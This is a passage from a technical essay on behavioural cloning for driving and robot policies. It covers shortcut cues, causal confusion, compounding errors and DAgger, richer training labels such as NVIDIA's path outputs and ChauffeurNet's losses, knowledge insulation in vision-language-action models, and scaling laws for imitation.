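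The researchers reproduced the problem with a real robot. They fine-tuned a policy called π0 on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the instruction for the second task with the camera at viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first task, because it had learned to choose the task by the camera's position.

Their explanation is that the collection consists of many separate parts, each recorded in a few places with a few tasks. They measure how much a viewpoint reveals about the position of an object with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if it reveals nothing and 1 if it reveals everything. For two equally large parts that share no viewpoints or positions, the value is

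$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ is the total variety of viewpoints and positions within the two parts, measured in bits. If each part has one viewpoint and one position, $C = 0$ and the viewpoint reveals the position completely. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common positions in each part, every one of the four entropies is 2 bits, so $C = 8$ and the value falls to 1/3. Yet each viewpoint still reveals which part an image came from, and so which four of the eight positions are possible. Removing that clue requires overlap between the parts, for example by filming the same objects from both sets of viewpoints. Xing and colleagues report that artificially varying existing images can also reduce shortcuts when new recordings are impractical.

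More data can help if it includes cases where the cause and the correlate differ. In some of de Haan and colleagues' tasks, policies that received the previous action caught up after many more demonstrations, perhaps because these included more moments when the action changed. But Codevilla and colleagues found that adding driving data had diminishing returns and worsened performance in unfamiliar environments. They suggest that most of the extra footage repeated common behaviour, which can strengthen a misleading correlation.

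The evidence that larger networks rely less on wrong cues is less direct. Codevilla and colleagues found that bigger models responded better to traffic lights and moving objects in new conditions. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reports that cloning human-like behaviour can require networks of up to 500 million parameters, even when the input is a description of the state instead of an image. It discusses two possible explanations, that human-like data are hard to clone and that the method used to generate actions needs large networks. But it measures task performance, not reliance on wrong cues, so the larger networks may have relied less on those cues or may only have fitted complicated behaviour better.

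Theory also gives reason to doubt that size alone is enough. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that cloning is not guaranteed to match the demonstrator when hidden factors influence the demonstrations. Suppose a driver slows down for brake lights two cars ahead that the network's camera cannot see. The network may learn to slow down for something else that often appears in heavy traffic, such as a roadside sign. Using the sign would improve its predictions even with unlimited recordings from the same road.

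*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tested imitation methods in simulated mazes where hidden factors, either wind or tremors, disturbed the robots. When the pattern of disturbances changed, every method that used all the available observations failed almost every time. Versions that selected their inputs by causal analysis generally kept much more of their performance, although one failed completely in the harder mazes. These methods were more elaborate forms of imitation than behavioural cloning, so the results support the general argument but do not show how cloning changes with scale.

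### How to recognise a wrong cue

A network may have learned the wrong cue if it has a low error on recorded frames but drives poorly in closed loop. Zadok and colleagues found only a weak correlation between this error and driving performance, and judged their networks by how long they stayed on the track. However, a network that steers by the right cue can also fail once it drifts into unfamiliar positions. The evidence is stronger if adding an input improves the predictions but makes the driving worse, or if removing one does the reverse.

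A closed-loop test also has to break the link between the suspected cue and the label. PilotNet's simulator was a closed-loop test, but it produced the same distortions as the training images, so a network could do well in it by using the shortcut. The recordings from the left and right sides of the lane exposed the problem because steering by the distortions then led to a different path from steering by the lane centre.

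The other sign is that the output responds to a change that should not matter. For lane keeping, an experimenter could move a fence in the image by half a metre, leave the lane where it is, and compare the change in steering with the effect of moving the lane by the same amount. Editing a similar-sized patch of sky would help show whether the network was responding to the fence or to traces of the editing. The experimenter should also check whether the network fails to respond to changes that do matter. A copycat driver may respond to none of the irrelevant edits and still stay stopped when the traffic light turns green.

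## What can the action label not teach?

A network that learns a shortcut usually had a better cue available in the same images. In other cases, the recorded actions lack the information the network needs, whichever cue it uses. A property of the scene may never affect the action, or drivers may respond to the same scene in different ways. The situation may be too rare to influence training, or the driver may have known something that the camera did not record. The policy may also reach situations that no recorded driver faced.

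### Properties that never change the action

At a red light, a driver brakes but does not turn the wheel. If steering is the only label, the average steering angle is the same whether the light is red or green, so encoding the colour can't lower the loss. The colour may still be decodable, because training does not reliably remove information that isn't needed to predict the label.

Traffic lights stand at junctions, where drivers steer differently, so training on steering angle may teach a network to detect a light but not which lamp is lit. If a probe could detect traffic lights from the network's activations, that would not show that the network has learned when to stop.

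Adding the pedals to the label helps a network learn about traffic lights only if the demonstrator obeys them. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, trained networks to predict both steering and acceleration from a person's driving in the CARLA simulator, but their driver ignored traffic lights and stop signs. The colour of the light therefore had no effect on the recorded steering or acceleration. The usual remedy is to record a driver who responds to a property such as the light's colour and include that response in the label, or to add the property itself as an auxiliary label.

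It is often desirable for a network to ignore what doesn't affect the action. Gammelli and colleagues note that much of the information in a demonstration is irrelevant to the task, and that a central challenge is to extract the part worth imitating. Action labels help with this because encoding details such as billboards does little to improve a network's predictions of the action. But which details do improve those predictions depends on how the demonstrator behaved, and a passenger may need the car to respond to other things as well.

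### Several reasonable actions for one image

If an obstacle stands in the middle of a straight road, and half the drivers steer left around it and half steer right, a steering value of zero minimises the squared error. Zero is also the correct output on an empty straight road, so a network can reach the lowest possible error without distinguishing the two scenes. If the obstacle stood to one side, the drivers would agree on how to avoid it, and the network would have to detect it to minimise the error.

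A policy that outputs a distribution must detect the central obstacle, because it should give nearly all the probability to going straight on the empty road but divide it between left and right in front of the obstacle. The policy must also commit to one side. If it draws a new action ten times a second, the left and right turns will largely cancel until the car has drifted far enough that the image makes one side more likely. Codevilla and colleagues quote a similar observation by Pomerleau, who found that ALVINN's steering oscillated at a fork because it could output two very different directions. One remedy is action chunking, in which the policy chooses a short sequence of actions and carries it out before choosing again.

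At a junction, the car must go where the passenger wants, not just commit to a direction. Codevilla and colleagues write that the relation between image and action is "no longer a function" there, since the same view can precede a left turn, a right turn or neither. Their method, conditional imitation learning, gives the network a command as well as the image. While recording, the driver pressed a button to indicate one of four commands: follow the road, or turn left, go straight or turn right at the next intersection. In their best design, all four commands share the layers that process the image, and the command selects which of four sets of output layers to use. The loss is still the squared error, but the average action among frames marked "left" is a sensible left turn.

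Codevilla and colleagues trained the network with commands on two hours of driving in one simulated town. It reached its destination in 88% of episodes there and in 64% of episodes in a new town. A network without commands succeeded in 20% of episodes in the first town and about a quarter in the second. It had no information about where it was supposed to go, so its lower success rate doesn't show that it had learned less about roads. In the training town, it drove 5.76 kilometres between infractions, compared with 2.34 for the network with commands, although the researchers caution that the network without commands could take the simpler route at each junction.

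Another network received an arrow pointing to the destination instead of a command. It succeeded in only 24% and 30% of episodes, and tended to leave the road and head straight for the goal. The direction of the destination does not determine the next turn without a map of the streets, so the arrow left much of the ambiguity unresolved.

Later work continued to use route commands. *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (2019) uses them in a car with three forward-facing cameras, and *End-to-End Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-Learning* (2024) builds on the design with separate output layers.

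### Rare cases

Suppose one frame in 10,000 shows a situation that needs an unusual response, and a network that ignores the situation gets the steering angle wrong by 0.1. The squared error on that frame is 0.01, which adds 0.000001 to the mean loss. If the mean loss is ordinarily 0.0001, ignoring the situation raises it by 1%. Variation between training runs could easily hide a difference this small, even if the mistake causes a crash.

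If one in 10,000 of NVIDIA's 2.6 million unselected frames showed a rare event, that would be 260 frames, or 26 seconds of video, and these might come from only a handful of events. With long training, the network could still fit them. Late in training, errors on ordinary frames go in both directions, so their effects on the weights largely cancel, while errors on the rare frames may all push the weights in the same direction. But with so few events, the network could fit them by memorising the surroundings instead of learning what made the response necessary.

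The usual remedy is to give rare frames more weight. With a weight of 100, ignoring the rare situation would add about as much to the training loss as all the ordinary errors together. NVIDIA included a higher proportion of curves for this reason, and Codevilla and colleagues filled each training batch with equal numbers of frames for each command, which kept ordinary road-following from dominating.

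This works only if someone knows which frames matter. Gammelli and colleagues describe two alternatives. One weights each recorded action by how much better it is than the average action in the same state, which requires a reward. The other collects more demonstrations where the policy's own confidence estimate is low. But if the network doesn't encode what is unusual about a scene, that estimate may be as high there as on an ordinary road.

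### What the driver knew and the network did not

Codevilla and colleagues write the demonstrator's action as $a = E(o, h)$, where $o$ is the observation and $h$ is whatever else influenced the driver, such as intentions or prior knowledge. Commands reveal part of $h$, but $h$ may also include details that only the driver could see. Even in their simulator, the driver saw images of 800 × 600 pixels, about 27 times as many pixels as the network's 200 × 88, and could have reacted to distant objects that the network could not make out.

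Suppose a driver on a street checks over her shoulder and sees a cyclist beside the car 10% of the time. When she sees one, she steers −0.002 to leave more room, and otherwise she goes straight. The forward camera never shows the cyclist. Under squared error, the best prediction is always −0.0002, a slight pull to the left that is too weak when the cyclist is there and unnecessary otherwise.

Outputting a distribution helps with the obstacle, but it would not help here. The policy would move over in 10% of cases, whether or not there was a cyclist. From the recordings alone, we can't tell whether a driver chose freely between two good actions or responded to something hidden, because both appear as similar images with different labels. If the cause is hidden, the network needs the missing information, for example from a side camera. Without it, the network may also learn to rely on something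 visible that tends to accompany the hidden cause, which is a form of causal confusion.

### How small errors compound

Even if every recorded action has a visible cause, the policy's own mistakes may lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how much this covariate shift can degrade the policy's performance.

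Consider a drive of $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator at step $t$, measured in the situations the demonstrator encounters, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. Until its first mistake, the policy has acted exactly like the demonstrator and is in the same situation. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. In the worst case it never recovers, and pays the full cost of 1 at that step and all later ones. The expected extra cost is then at most

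$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t=T^2\epsilon.$$

With an error rate of 0.0001 and 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten frames per second, the policy makes 0.01 mistakes on average. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the policy would lose an average of 0.01 steps. The quadratic bound allows an average loss of 1 step, a hundred times as much, but the loss could be that high only if all the mistakes came at the first step. If they are spread evenly, the worst case is about half as bad, because there is about a 1% chance of a mistake and an average of about 50 steps remain after it.

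*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites one such case, a sequence-prediction task by Kääriäinen. The learner receives the correct previous output as input during training, but must use its own previous output when tested. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 0.50 expected mistakes for the numbers above.

Mistakes in driving usually do less harm than this, because a car that is slightly off course can return. Let $u$ be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the policy drives the first part of the route and the demonstrator drives the rest. Letting the policy drive one step longer adds at most $u$ times the probability of a mistake at that step. Over all $T$ steps, the added cost is therefore at most $uT\epsilon$. If a mistake adds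 at most five steps' worth of cost, the bound in the example is 0.05 instead of 1.

But this bound requires a low error rate in the situations the policy itself creates. Low error on recorded demonstrations doesn't guarantee that, because a policy can match the driver perfectly near the lane centre and still steer badly half a metre away.

### Asking the demonstrator again

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), introduced by Ross and colleagues, collects the missing labels in a loop:

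1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy drive and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one policy has an expected extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy on the situations from all $N$ rounds. The guarantee is therefore useful only if one policy can handle all these situations well. $\epsilon_N$ could be higher than the error in ordinary cloning because the data include more kinds of scene.

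*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the demonstrator's job as judging the learner's action and correcting it if it is wrong. This is easy when the demonstrator is a program, but a person would have to give exact steering values for a car they are not controlling, and early policies could be dangerous on a real road. DAgger therefore lets the demonstrator control the car for some of the data collection, especially in the first rounds.

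NVIDIA computed corrective labels for shifted and rotated images, so it did not need a demonstrator. Codevilla and colleagues also used cameras pointing to the left and right, but the resulting policies were not robust enough, so they added a slowly changing disturbance to the driver's steering. The car drifted off course and the driver had to bring it back. The label was the driver's correction, without the disturbance. The drivers found this exhausting, but only about 12 minutes of the two hours of training data came from disturbed driving.

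### When quadratic growth is avoidable

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that behavioural cloning can do better on long tasks than the quadratic bound suggests. They bound how much worse the clone performs than the driver it imitates in terms of the number of recorded drives instead of the error rate per step.

The simplest case shows why this helps. Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies, one of which matches the demonstrator exactly. A policy that deviates somewhere in a drive with probability $\delta$ has a probability of only $(1-\delta)^n$ of matching all $n$ recorded drives. A policy that does match them all is therefore unlikely to have a $\delta$ much above $\log|\Pi|/n$. Since a deviation can cost at most $T$, the extra cost is at most roughly

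$$T\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

With a million possible policies, 10,000 recorded drives and 100 steps, the bound is about 0.14. Doubling the length of the drive doubles this bound but quadruples $T^2\epsilon$. The quadratic bound is still correct for a given error rate per step, but the number of demonstrations required need not grow quadratically with the length of the drive.

Foster and colleagues prove their result for training with the negative log-likelihood, and extend it to demonstrators who vary their actions. The result requires the policy to use the same parameters at every time step. If each step has its own policy, the gap between the clone and the demonstrator again grows quadratically with the length of the task. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen this gap.

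Human driving fits these assumptions poorly. When the demonstrator's actions vary at random and performance is scored at every step, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case unless mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense. The policy must also be able to match the demonstrator, which it can't do if the demonstrator used information the policy doesn't have. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that cloning is often unstable in practice and that asking the demonstrator for corrections often helps, and suggest that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

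### Why continuous actions are harder

Steering also differs from a chess move because it is continuous. Under the bounds above, an action is correct only if it matches the demonstrator's exactly. If a driver steers 0.02 and the network steers 0.0200001, the network has made a mistake. A very accurate steering network can therefore have an error rate of 1, in which case the bounds guarantee nothing.

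*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small numerical errors can grow exponentially. It constructs systems for which any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations can have an error over $T$ steps of use that is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. Adding the same random noise in every state doesn't help. The systems are stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away both when no one acts and when the demonstrator is in control.

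A simplified version of their argument shows how the errors grow. Let $x$ be the distance from the correct course, and suppose it changes at each step according to

$$x_{t+1}=\pm1.05\,x_t+u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the action and the learner doesn't know which sign is correct. The demonstrator is always exactly on course, so the recordings don't reveal the sign. If the policy responds with $u = kx$, the error is multiplied at each step by $k + 1.05$ or $k - 1.05$. Choosing $k = -1.05$ removes the error in one case but more than doubles its size at each step in the other. Doing nothing lets it grow by 5% in both, and no other $k$ has a better worst case.

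In the main proof, unlike in this example, the systems are stable and would be safe if the policy did nothing. But such a policy wouldn't match the demonstrator in the recorded situations. Any smooth policy that does match the demonstrator there must make one of the two possible systems unstable.

In simulations of such a system, a clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but it performed worse when it controlled the system. Random actions did better than every learned policy. Action chunking and Diffusion Policy did better than ordinary cloning. The demonstrator was deterministic, so their advantage can't have come from handling situations where more than one action is reasonable.

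These are worst cases, and a real steering wheel doesn't reverse direction at random. The paper also shows that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrations are spread smoothly enough over the surrounding situations and the demonstrator's control is stable. This supports recording recoveries, as Codevilla and colleagues did, because a driver who strays slightly and then corrects shows how to respond when the car is off the ideal path.

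A different remedy uses the existing demonstrations while the policy is running. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that retrieves the recorded situations most similar to the current one. For each, a network predicts an action from the recorded action and the difference between that situation and the current one, then combines the predictions. The paper reports improvements of 15% to 46% over standard cloning in control and robot manipulation tasks. This method can make the policy less erratic near the demonstrations, but it can't supply a response that no demonstration contains, such as what to do on Yu's untried grass verge.

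### Failures of representation and failures of coverage

Suppose a driver follows the invented steering law $1/r = c - 0.01e - 0.1h$, where $c$ is the road's curvature, $e$ is the car's offset from the lane centre and $h$ is its heading error. If the driver always stays centred and aligned with the lane, every label equals $c$. The network may still encode $e$, because the filters it uses to find the curve also respond to the lane's position. But the labels don't determine how its later layers should respond to an offset, so a probe could recover the offset perfectly while the network steers the car off the road. The training data lacks off-centre examples, and the remedy is to add labelled images from those positions.

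If the network's filters don't respond to the road edges in a new town, the probe fails as well. In that case the representation has failed, and more off-centre images from the old town might not help.

Codevilla and colleagues tested the effects of removing two parts of their training: the 12 minutes of disturbed driving, and random changes to the images, such as different contrast, blur and masked patches.

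| Training | Success in the training town | Success in the new town |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88% | 64% |
| Without disturbed driving | 56% | 22% |
| Without random image changes | 80% | 0% |

When trained without disturbed driving, the network did much worse even in its training town, which suggests a failure of coverage. On the model truck, removing the disturbed driving raised the average number of interventions from 0.67 to 8.67. When trained without the image changes, the network still did well in its training town but never succeeded in the new town. This looks more like a failure of representation, since the features it had learned did not work with the new scenery.

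These comparisons don't separate the two failures completely. Disturbed driving also provided new views of the road, and Codevilla and colleagues did not probe their networks. When the driver never strays, encoding the offset separately also does less to reduce the training loss, so poor coverage can contribute to a poor representation.

A more direct test would start with the network trained without disturbed driving, freeze the layers that process the image, and train only the later layers on the 12 minutes of recoveries. If its success rate in the training town rose from 56% to nearly 88%, the frozen layers must already have encoded the information needed for recovery. If the rate stayed low despite flexible later layers and enough training, the cause would probably be the representation in the frozen layers.

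## Do richer labels produce better representations?

If a steering value leaves out much of what a driving network needs, the network can be trained to predict more. By 2020 NVIDIA had replaced PilotNet's single-number output with a path of 100 points in three dimensions, spaced a metre apart. The network also predicted the lane's boundaries, even on roads without painted lines. It output a separate path for each of seven manoeuvres: staying in the lane, the first and second halves of a lane change to either side, and taking the left or right branch where the road splits. A navigation system chose which path to follow.

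Bojarski and colleagues gave three reasons for the change. The same steering angle can produce different paths, depending on the vehicle, the road surface and the slope across the road. A steering angle also doesn't show where the car will go next, and it is hard to combine with an obstacle detector's output. These reasons concern how the rest of the car uses the network's output, not what the network learns about the road.

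The new label probably also affected what the network learned. Under the invented steering law, a gentle bend and a straight road with a misaligned car shared a steering value. The lane centre was also in the same places 0 and 20 metres ahead, but at 40 metres it was four metres to the right in the bend and only two on the straight road. A network trained to predict the whole path has to distinguish these scenes. However, the label's 300 numbers are far from independent, because roads bend smoothly and a few quantities such as offset, heading and curvature determine most of the path.

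The source of the label also changed, from the human driver's path to the line midway between lane edges that people had marked. The new label describes the road instead of the driver's action, so training on it is no longer behavioural cloning in the strict sense. Finding lane edges encoded in the 2020 network would therefore be weak evidence for the 2016 claim.

Early versions of PilotNet averaged about 10 kilometres between interventions on the Garden State Parkway, while the best version in 2020 averaged about 500 kilometres on highways, excluding places where they split or merge. But besides using a richer label, NVIDIA had collected data in the United States, Japan and Europe, adopted a deeper network and improved the controller that follows the path. Giving distant parts of the road more pixels alone raised the distance between failures in simulation by 50%. The team reported no comparison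 in which only the label changed, so we can't tell how much the richer label contributed.

### Steering with and without explicit vision

In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) kept the action label fixed and varied the help the network received with vision. They were testing the assumption that "perceptual capabilities will arise in the model as needed" when a network learns only to act. Their networks learned to steer a car through a city and a dirt bike along trails in the video game Grand Theft Auto V by copying the game's autopilot. Steering was the only action label because a separate controller kept the speed constant.

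They compared three kinds of network:

- One received the camera image along with correct maps of the scene, taken from the game. These showed the type of object at each pixel, its distance, its motion and its surface colour.
- Another had to predict these maps from the images. It learned to do so from the game's correct maps, but had no access to them when it drove.
- A third had the same structure as the second but learned everything from steering, with no maps to copy.

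Each network normally learned from 100,000 frames, or about 3.5 hours of driving. On routes in areas absent from the training data, a network given the correct maps succeeded roughly twice as often as a simpler network given only images. Predicted maps also improved the success rate significantly. The network that learned everything from steering improved with more data, but needed about ten times as much to match the one that had learned to predict the maps.

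On routes from the training set, success rates were almost the same. In the city, they were 97% with correct maps, 100% with predicted maps and 97% with steering labels alone. The steering labels were therefore enough for the network to drive well on familiar roads, but the features it learned there did not transfer well.

The comparison controls for the number of frames but not for the amount of supervision. A 128 × 128 image has one steering value but 16,384 object-type labels, one per pixel. The maps of object types and distances helped most, which makes sense because they show the drivable area and how far away obstacles are. Zhou and colleagues (2019) measured driving performance and did not probe the networks, so the evidence that the steering-only network had worse features is indirect.

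### Adding penalties to imitation

Even a network given a ready-made description of the scene can learn too little from a demonstrator's actions. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a planner developed at Waymo, a self-driving car company. A separate perception system gave the planner an overhead map with lanes, traffic lights and other road users already drawn in. The planner trained on about 26 million examples of human driving, equivalent to 60 days on the road, and learned to predict the car's path over the next two seconds.

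Imitation alone still led to collisions with parked cars. Good drivers do not hit things, so their recordings contain few examples that show what to avoid. Bansal and colleagues therefore altered some recorded paths so that the car strayed from its course, sometimes off the road or into another vehicle, and added losses that penalised such outcomes. The collision loss at future step $k$ was

$$L_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B_k(x,y)\,\mathrm{Obj}_k(x,y)$$

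where $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the map in pixels, $B_k$ is the predicted probability that the car will cover a pixel, and $\mathrm{Obj}_k$ is 1 where another road user will be and 0 elsewhere. The map had 400 × 400 pixels, each 20 centimetres wide. If the planner gave a probability of 0.8 to covering 50 pixels of a parked car, or two square metres, the loss would be 40/160,000 = 0.00025.

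Other added losses penalised leaving the road and departing from the shape of the recorded path. Two others used auxiliary labels, training the planner to predict which areas were road and where other road users would move. Bansal and colleagues tested five versions of the planner in closed loop, with 20 variations of each situation.

| Training | Passing a parked car | Returning to the lane on a curve |
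|---|---|---|
| Imitation | collided about half the time, sometimes got stuck | never recovered |
| With altered paths | collided about half the time | recovered about half the time |
| With altered paths and added losses | collided about half the time | recovered about half the time |
| Same, with half the weight on imitation | collided about half the time | always recovered |
| Same, with imitation switched off for a random half of examples | collided 10% of the time | always recovered |

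In these two situations, adding the losses made little difference until the researchers also reduced the influence of imitation. One likely reason is that the altered paths included bad driving, which the full imitation loss still trained the planner to copy. The best version in the table did worse than at least one other when approaching a slow car at high speed. It twice tried to get around the car and scraped the edge of the road. The researchers introduced all the added losses at once, so the results don't show what the two auxiliary labels contributed.

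On 10,000 recorded examples, the planner trained only by imitation predicted human paths more accurately than the final version, although it drove far worse. Comparing labels by prediction error would therefore have favoured the planner that drove worse.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether the final planner used particular features. It behaved correctly in all 20 scenarios with and without stop signs, and in all 20 with and without other vehicles. This is good evidence that it responded to both, but it did not have to learn to recognise either in a camera image.

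### Do driving planners still need perception labels?

Later planners learned directly from camera images, often with auxiliary labels for perception. *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how the 2023 planner UniAD was trained on object detection, tracking, mapping and predicting other vehicles' movements. PARA-Drive trained on such tasks in parallel and switched them off when the car was driving. Auxiliary labels can thus shape the shared features during training without adding computation while driving.

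*Interpretable End-to-End Driving Model for Implicit Scene Understanding* (2023) compared four auxiliary perception tasks in the CARLA simulator. The planner drove best with all four tasks and several successive lidar scans. Without the weather task, it failed to choose a driving strategy that suited the conditions. The overall gain came from both the extra labels and the extra lidar input.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the auxiliary labels from a planner called TransFuser. These labels were a map of the scene from above and the positions of other road users. They scored the planner's paths in recorded scenes out of 100, combining safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort. Removing the labels lowered the score only from 83.6 to 82.6.

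They then tried another source of supervision. During training, they gave the same images to a large vision network already trained on other data, and encouraged TransFuser's intermediate features to resemble that network's. They did not use the large network after training. They repeated this with five different vision networks.

| Extra training target | Score with perception labels | Score without perception labels |
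|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Features of a pretrained vision network | 88.8 to 89.3 | 86.4 to 89.1 |
| Features of a network with random weights | 82.0 | not given |

The perception labels added almost nothing with the best vision network. They helped more with less suitable networks, raising the lowest score from 86.4 to 88.8. Copying features from a network with random weights, which served as a control, made TransFuser slightly worse. The improvement from copying pretrained features therefore came from what the pretrained networks had learned, rather than from the number of values in the extra target.

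This study also measured perception directly, by comparing TransFuser's map of the scene from above with the true regions. The average overlap was 36.4%. Copying the features of DVGT, a pretrained network for driving scenes, raised it to 39.1%, while copying random features lowered it to 30.7%. Better driving therefore accompanied more accurate perception, but the more accurate maps may not have caused the better driving.

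Another planner from the same study scored 92.3 without perception labels, while similar versions with them scored 91.3 to 91.9. Zhang and colleagues also found gains in a closed-loop simulator, where TransFuser's overall score rose from 22.1 to 24.8. Both scores are low, so the planner still performed poorly with better features.

The 2024 navigation-guided planner used no perception labels and instead learned to predict its own future features. It reportedly drove accurately and efficiently. Like the robot policies of Xu and colleagues, it got its extra training target from the recordings themselves.

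None of these planners is evidence for returning to steering alone. TransFuser predicts a path even without its auxiliary labels, and the pretrained vision networks add knowledge learned from far more than driving data. Waymo's 2018 account and NVIDIA's 2020 account also describe paths combined with labels for the road, but they are too old to establish what the companies' current cars learn from.

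### When learning to act damages earlier knowledge

Training a pretrained network to act can damage what it learned earlier, a problem PilotNet did not have because it was not pretrained. Many robot policies, such as OpenVLA, are now vision-language-action models, which learn from web images and text before robot demonstrations. Developers often add a smaller module, called an action expert, to produce precise movements quickly, and this module starts with random weights.

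At first, the action expert's errors are a poor guide for adjusting the pretrained layers. The direction of each adjustment depends on the later weights, as in the earlier example with two weights, so if those weights are random, the first adjustments will be partly arbitrary.

In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence told a robot running the company's earlier policy, π0, to put a spoon in a bin. It ignored the instruction and picked up a piece of rubbish. Freezing the pretrained network prevented training from damaging it but did not work either, with a success rate of 0% in one comparison. The network's existing features were not sufficient for controlling the robot, so it still had to learn something from the demonstrations.

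Their solution, knowledge insulation, trains the pretrained network and the action expert on the same movements in different forms. The pretrained network predicts the movements as a sequence of tokens, much as it would predict words. The action expert uses the network's features to produce continuous movements, but its errors don't change the layers that computed those features. This relies on a stop-gradient operation, written $\mathrm{sg}$, which leaves a value unchanged but gives it a derivative of zero during training. If the pretrained layer computes $h = wx$ and the action expert outputs $\hat a = v\,\mathrm{sg}(h)$, then

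$$\frac{\partial(\hat a-a)^2}{\partial v}=2(\hat a-a)\,h,\qquad \frac{\partial(\hat a-a)^2}{\partial w}=0.$$

The error still trains the action expert's weight $v$, but only token prediction and any other tasks given to the pretrained network change its weight $w$.

The insulated policy followed instructions better than π0, which needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. Training the pretrained network on image captions and similar data helped it handle unfamiliar objects. On some tasks, this extra data preserved the policy's ability to follow instructions even without the stop-gradient operation that blocks the action expert's errors.

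The advantage was less clear on some tasks. On a set of tabletop tasks with a physical robot, the insulated policy scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On one group of long simulated tasks, the insulated policy succeeded 85.8% of the time and another method succeeded 94.5% of the time.

These results do not show that action labels are bad for representations, since the insulated network also learned from actions and did better than the frozen one because of it. The same recorded action can also be a more or less useful label depending on how it is encoded. Tokens that compressed a sequence of movements worked better than assigning a token to each rounded value, and even the simpler tokens worked better than training on continuous movements alone.

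Other developers have reported similar problems. *LabVLA* (2026), which describes a policy for laboratory robots, found that training the pretrained network directly on the action expert's errors made the network's features less reliable. *LabVLA* and *FineART* (2026), which describes a policy for two-armed robots, both use knowledge insulation. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists damage to earlier knowledge and slower training as risks of adding an untrained action expert.

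*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that in some designs the action expert receives the camera images and the instruction only through the pretrained network's features. If the damage means those features no longer distinguish a spoon from a piece of rubbish, the action expert can't tell them apart either.

### What hand-chosen labels can leave out

Labels chosen by people can also lose information. Bojarski and colleagues argue that hand-designed interfaces limit a driving system by restricting what passes between its parts. If a planner receives only lane boundaries and boxes for other road users, it can't respond to ice on the road or to a pedestrian looking at a phone. ChauffeurNet uses an input with this kind of limitation because such an input is easier to learn from and to simulate.

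An auxiliary label does not impose the same restriction. PilotNet's lane boundaries were an extra output, so its layers could still encode anything else in the image that helped to predict the path. The networks in the video-game experiment also received the camera image along with the maps, so their success is evidence for adding maps to the image but not for replacing the image with them.

Using a hand-chosen label as the main target is riskier. If a driver moves half a metre to the left to give a cyclist more room, the recorded path contains this response, but a label at the lane centre removes it, so the network can predict the label without encoding the cyclist. NVIDIA's measure of precision also doesn't distinguish this response from imprecise steering, because it deducts one point from 100 for each centimetre of typical deviation from the lane centre. PilotNet scored about 80 in simulation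 and human drivers typically scored 66, but some of the human deviation may have been good driving.

For PilotNet, the lane centre was still the better target, because training on human paths had led it to steer by distortions in the images. A label can therefore discard useful information and still improve the representation overall, if it also makes a shortcut less effective. Ideally, the training data would include both the lane centre and the driver's reasons for leaving it.

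### Could scale replace the extra labels?

Action labels alone might be sufficient, given enough demonstrations and a large enough network. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023) measured how behavioural cloning improves with scale in eight Atari games and in NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The demonstrators were programs, and the networks learned only to predict their actions. The Atari networks had up to 5 million parameters and about a billion examples per game. For NetHack, the main comparison used networks of up to 200 million parameters, and the researchers collected 55 billion examples.

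For each amount of computation $C$, they found the network size that gave the lowest loss on new games. This loss followed

$$L(C)=a\,C^{\gamma}+b$$

with a negative exponent $\gamma$, so it fell steadily towards a constant $b$ as computation increased. For NetHack, the best number of parameters grew roughly as $C^{0.61}$ and the best number of examples as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times as much computation, one should therefore use about four times as many parameters and two and a half times as many examples.

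Clones with lower loss also scored higher in every game. The clones matched their demonstrators in all the Atari games except Space Invaders. In NetHack, the best clone scored at least 1.7 times as much as earlier neural networks trained on recorded games, but fell short of the demonstrator's score of about 17,000.

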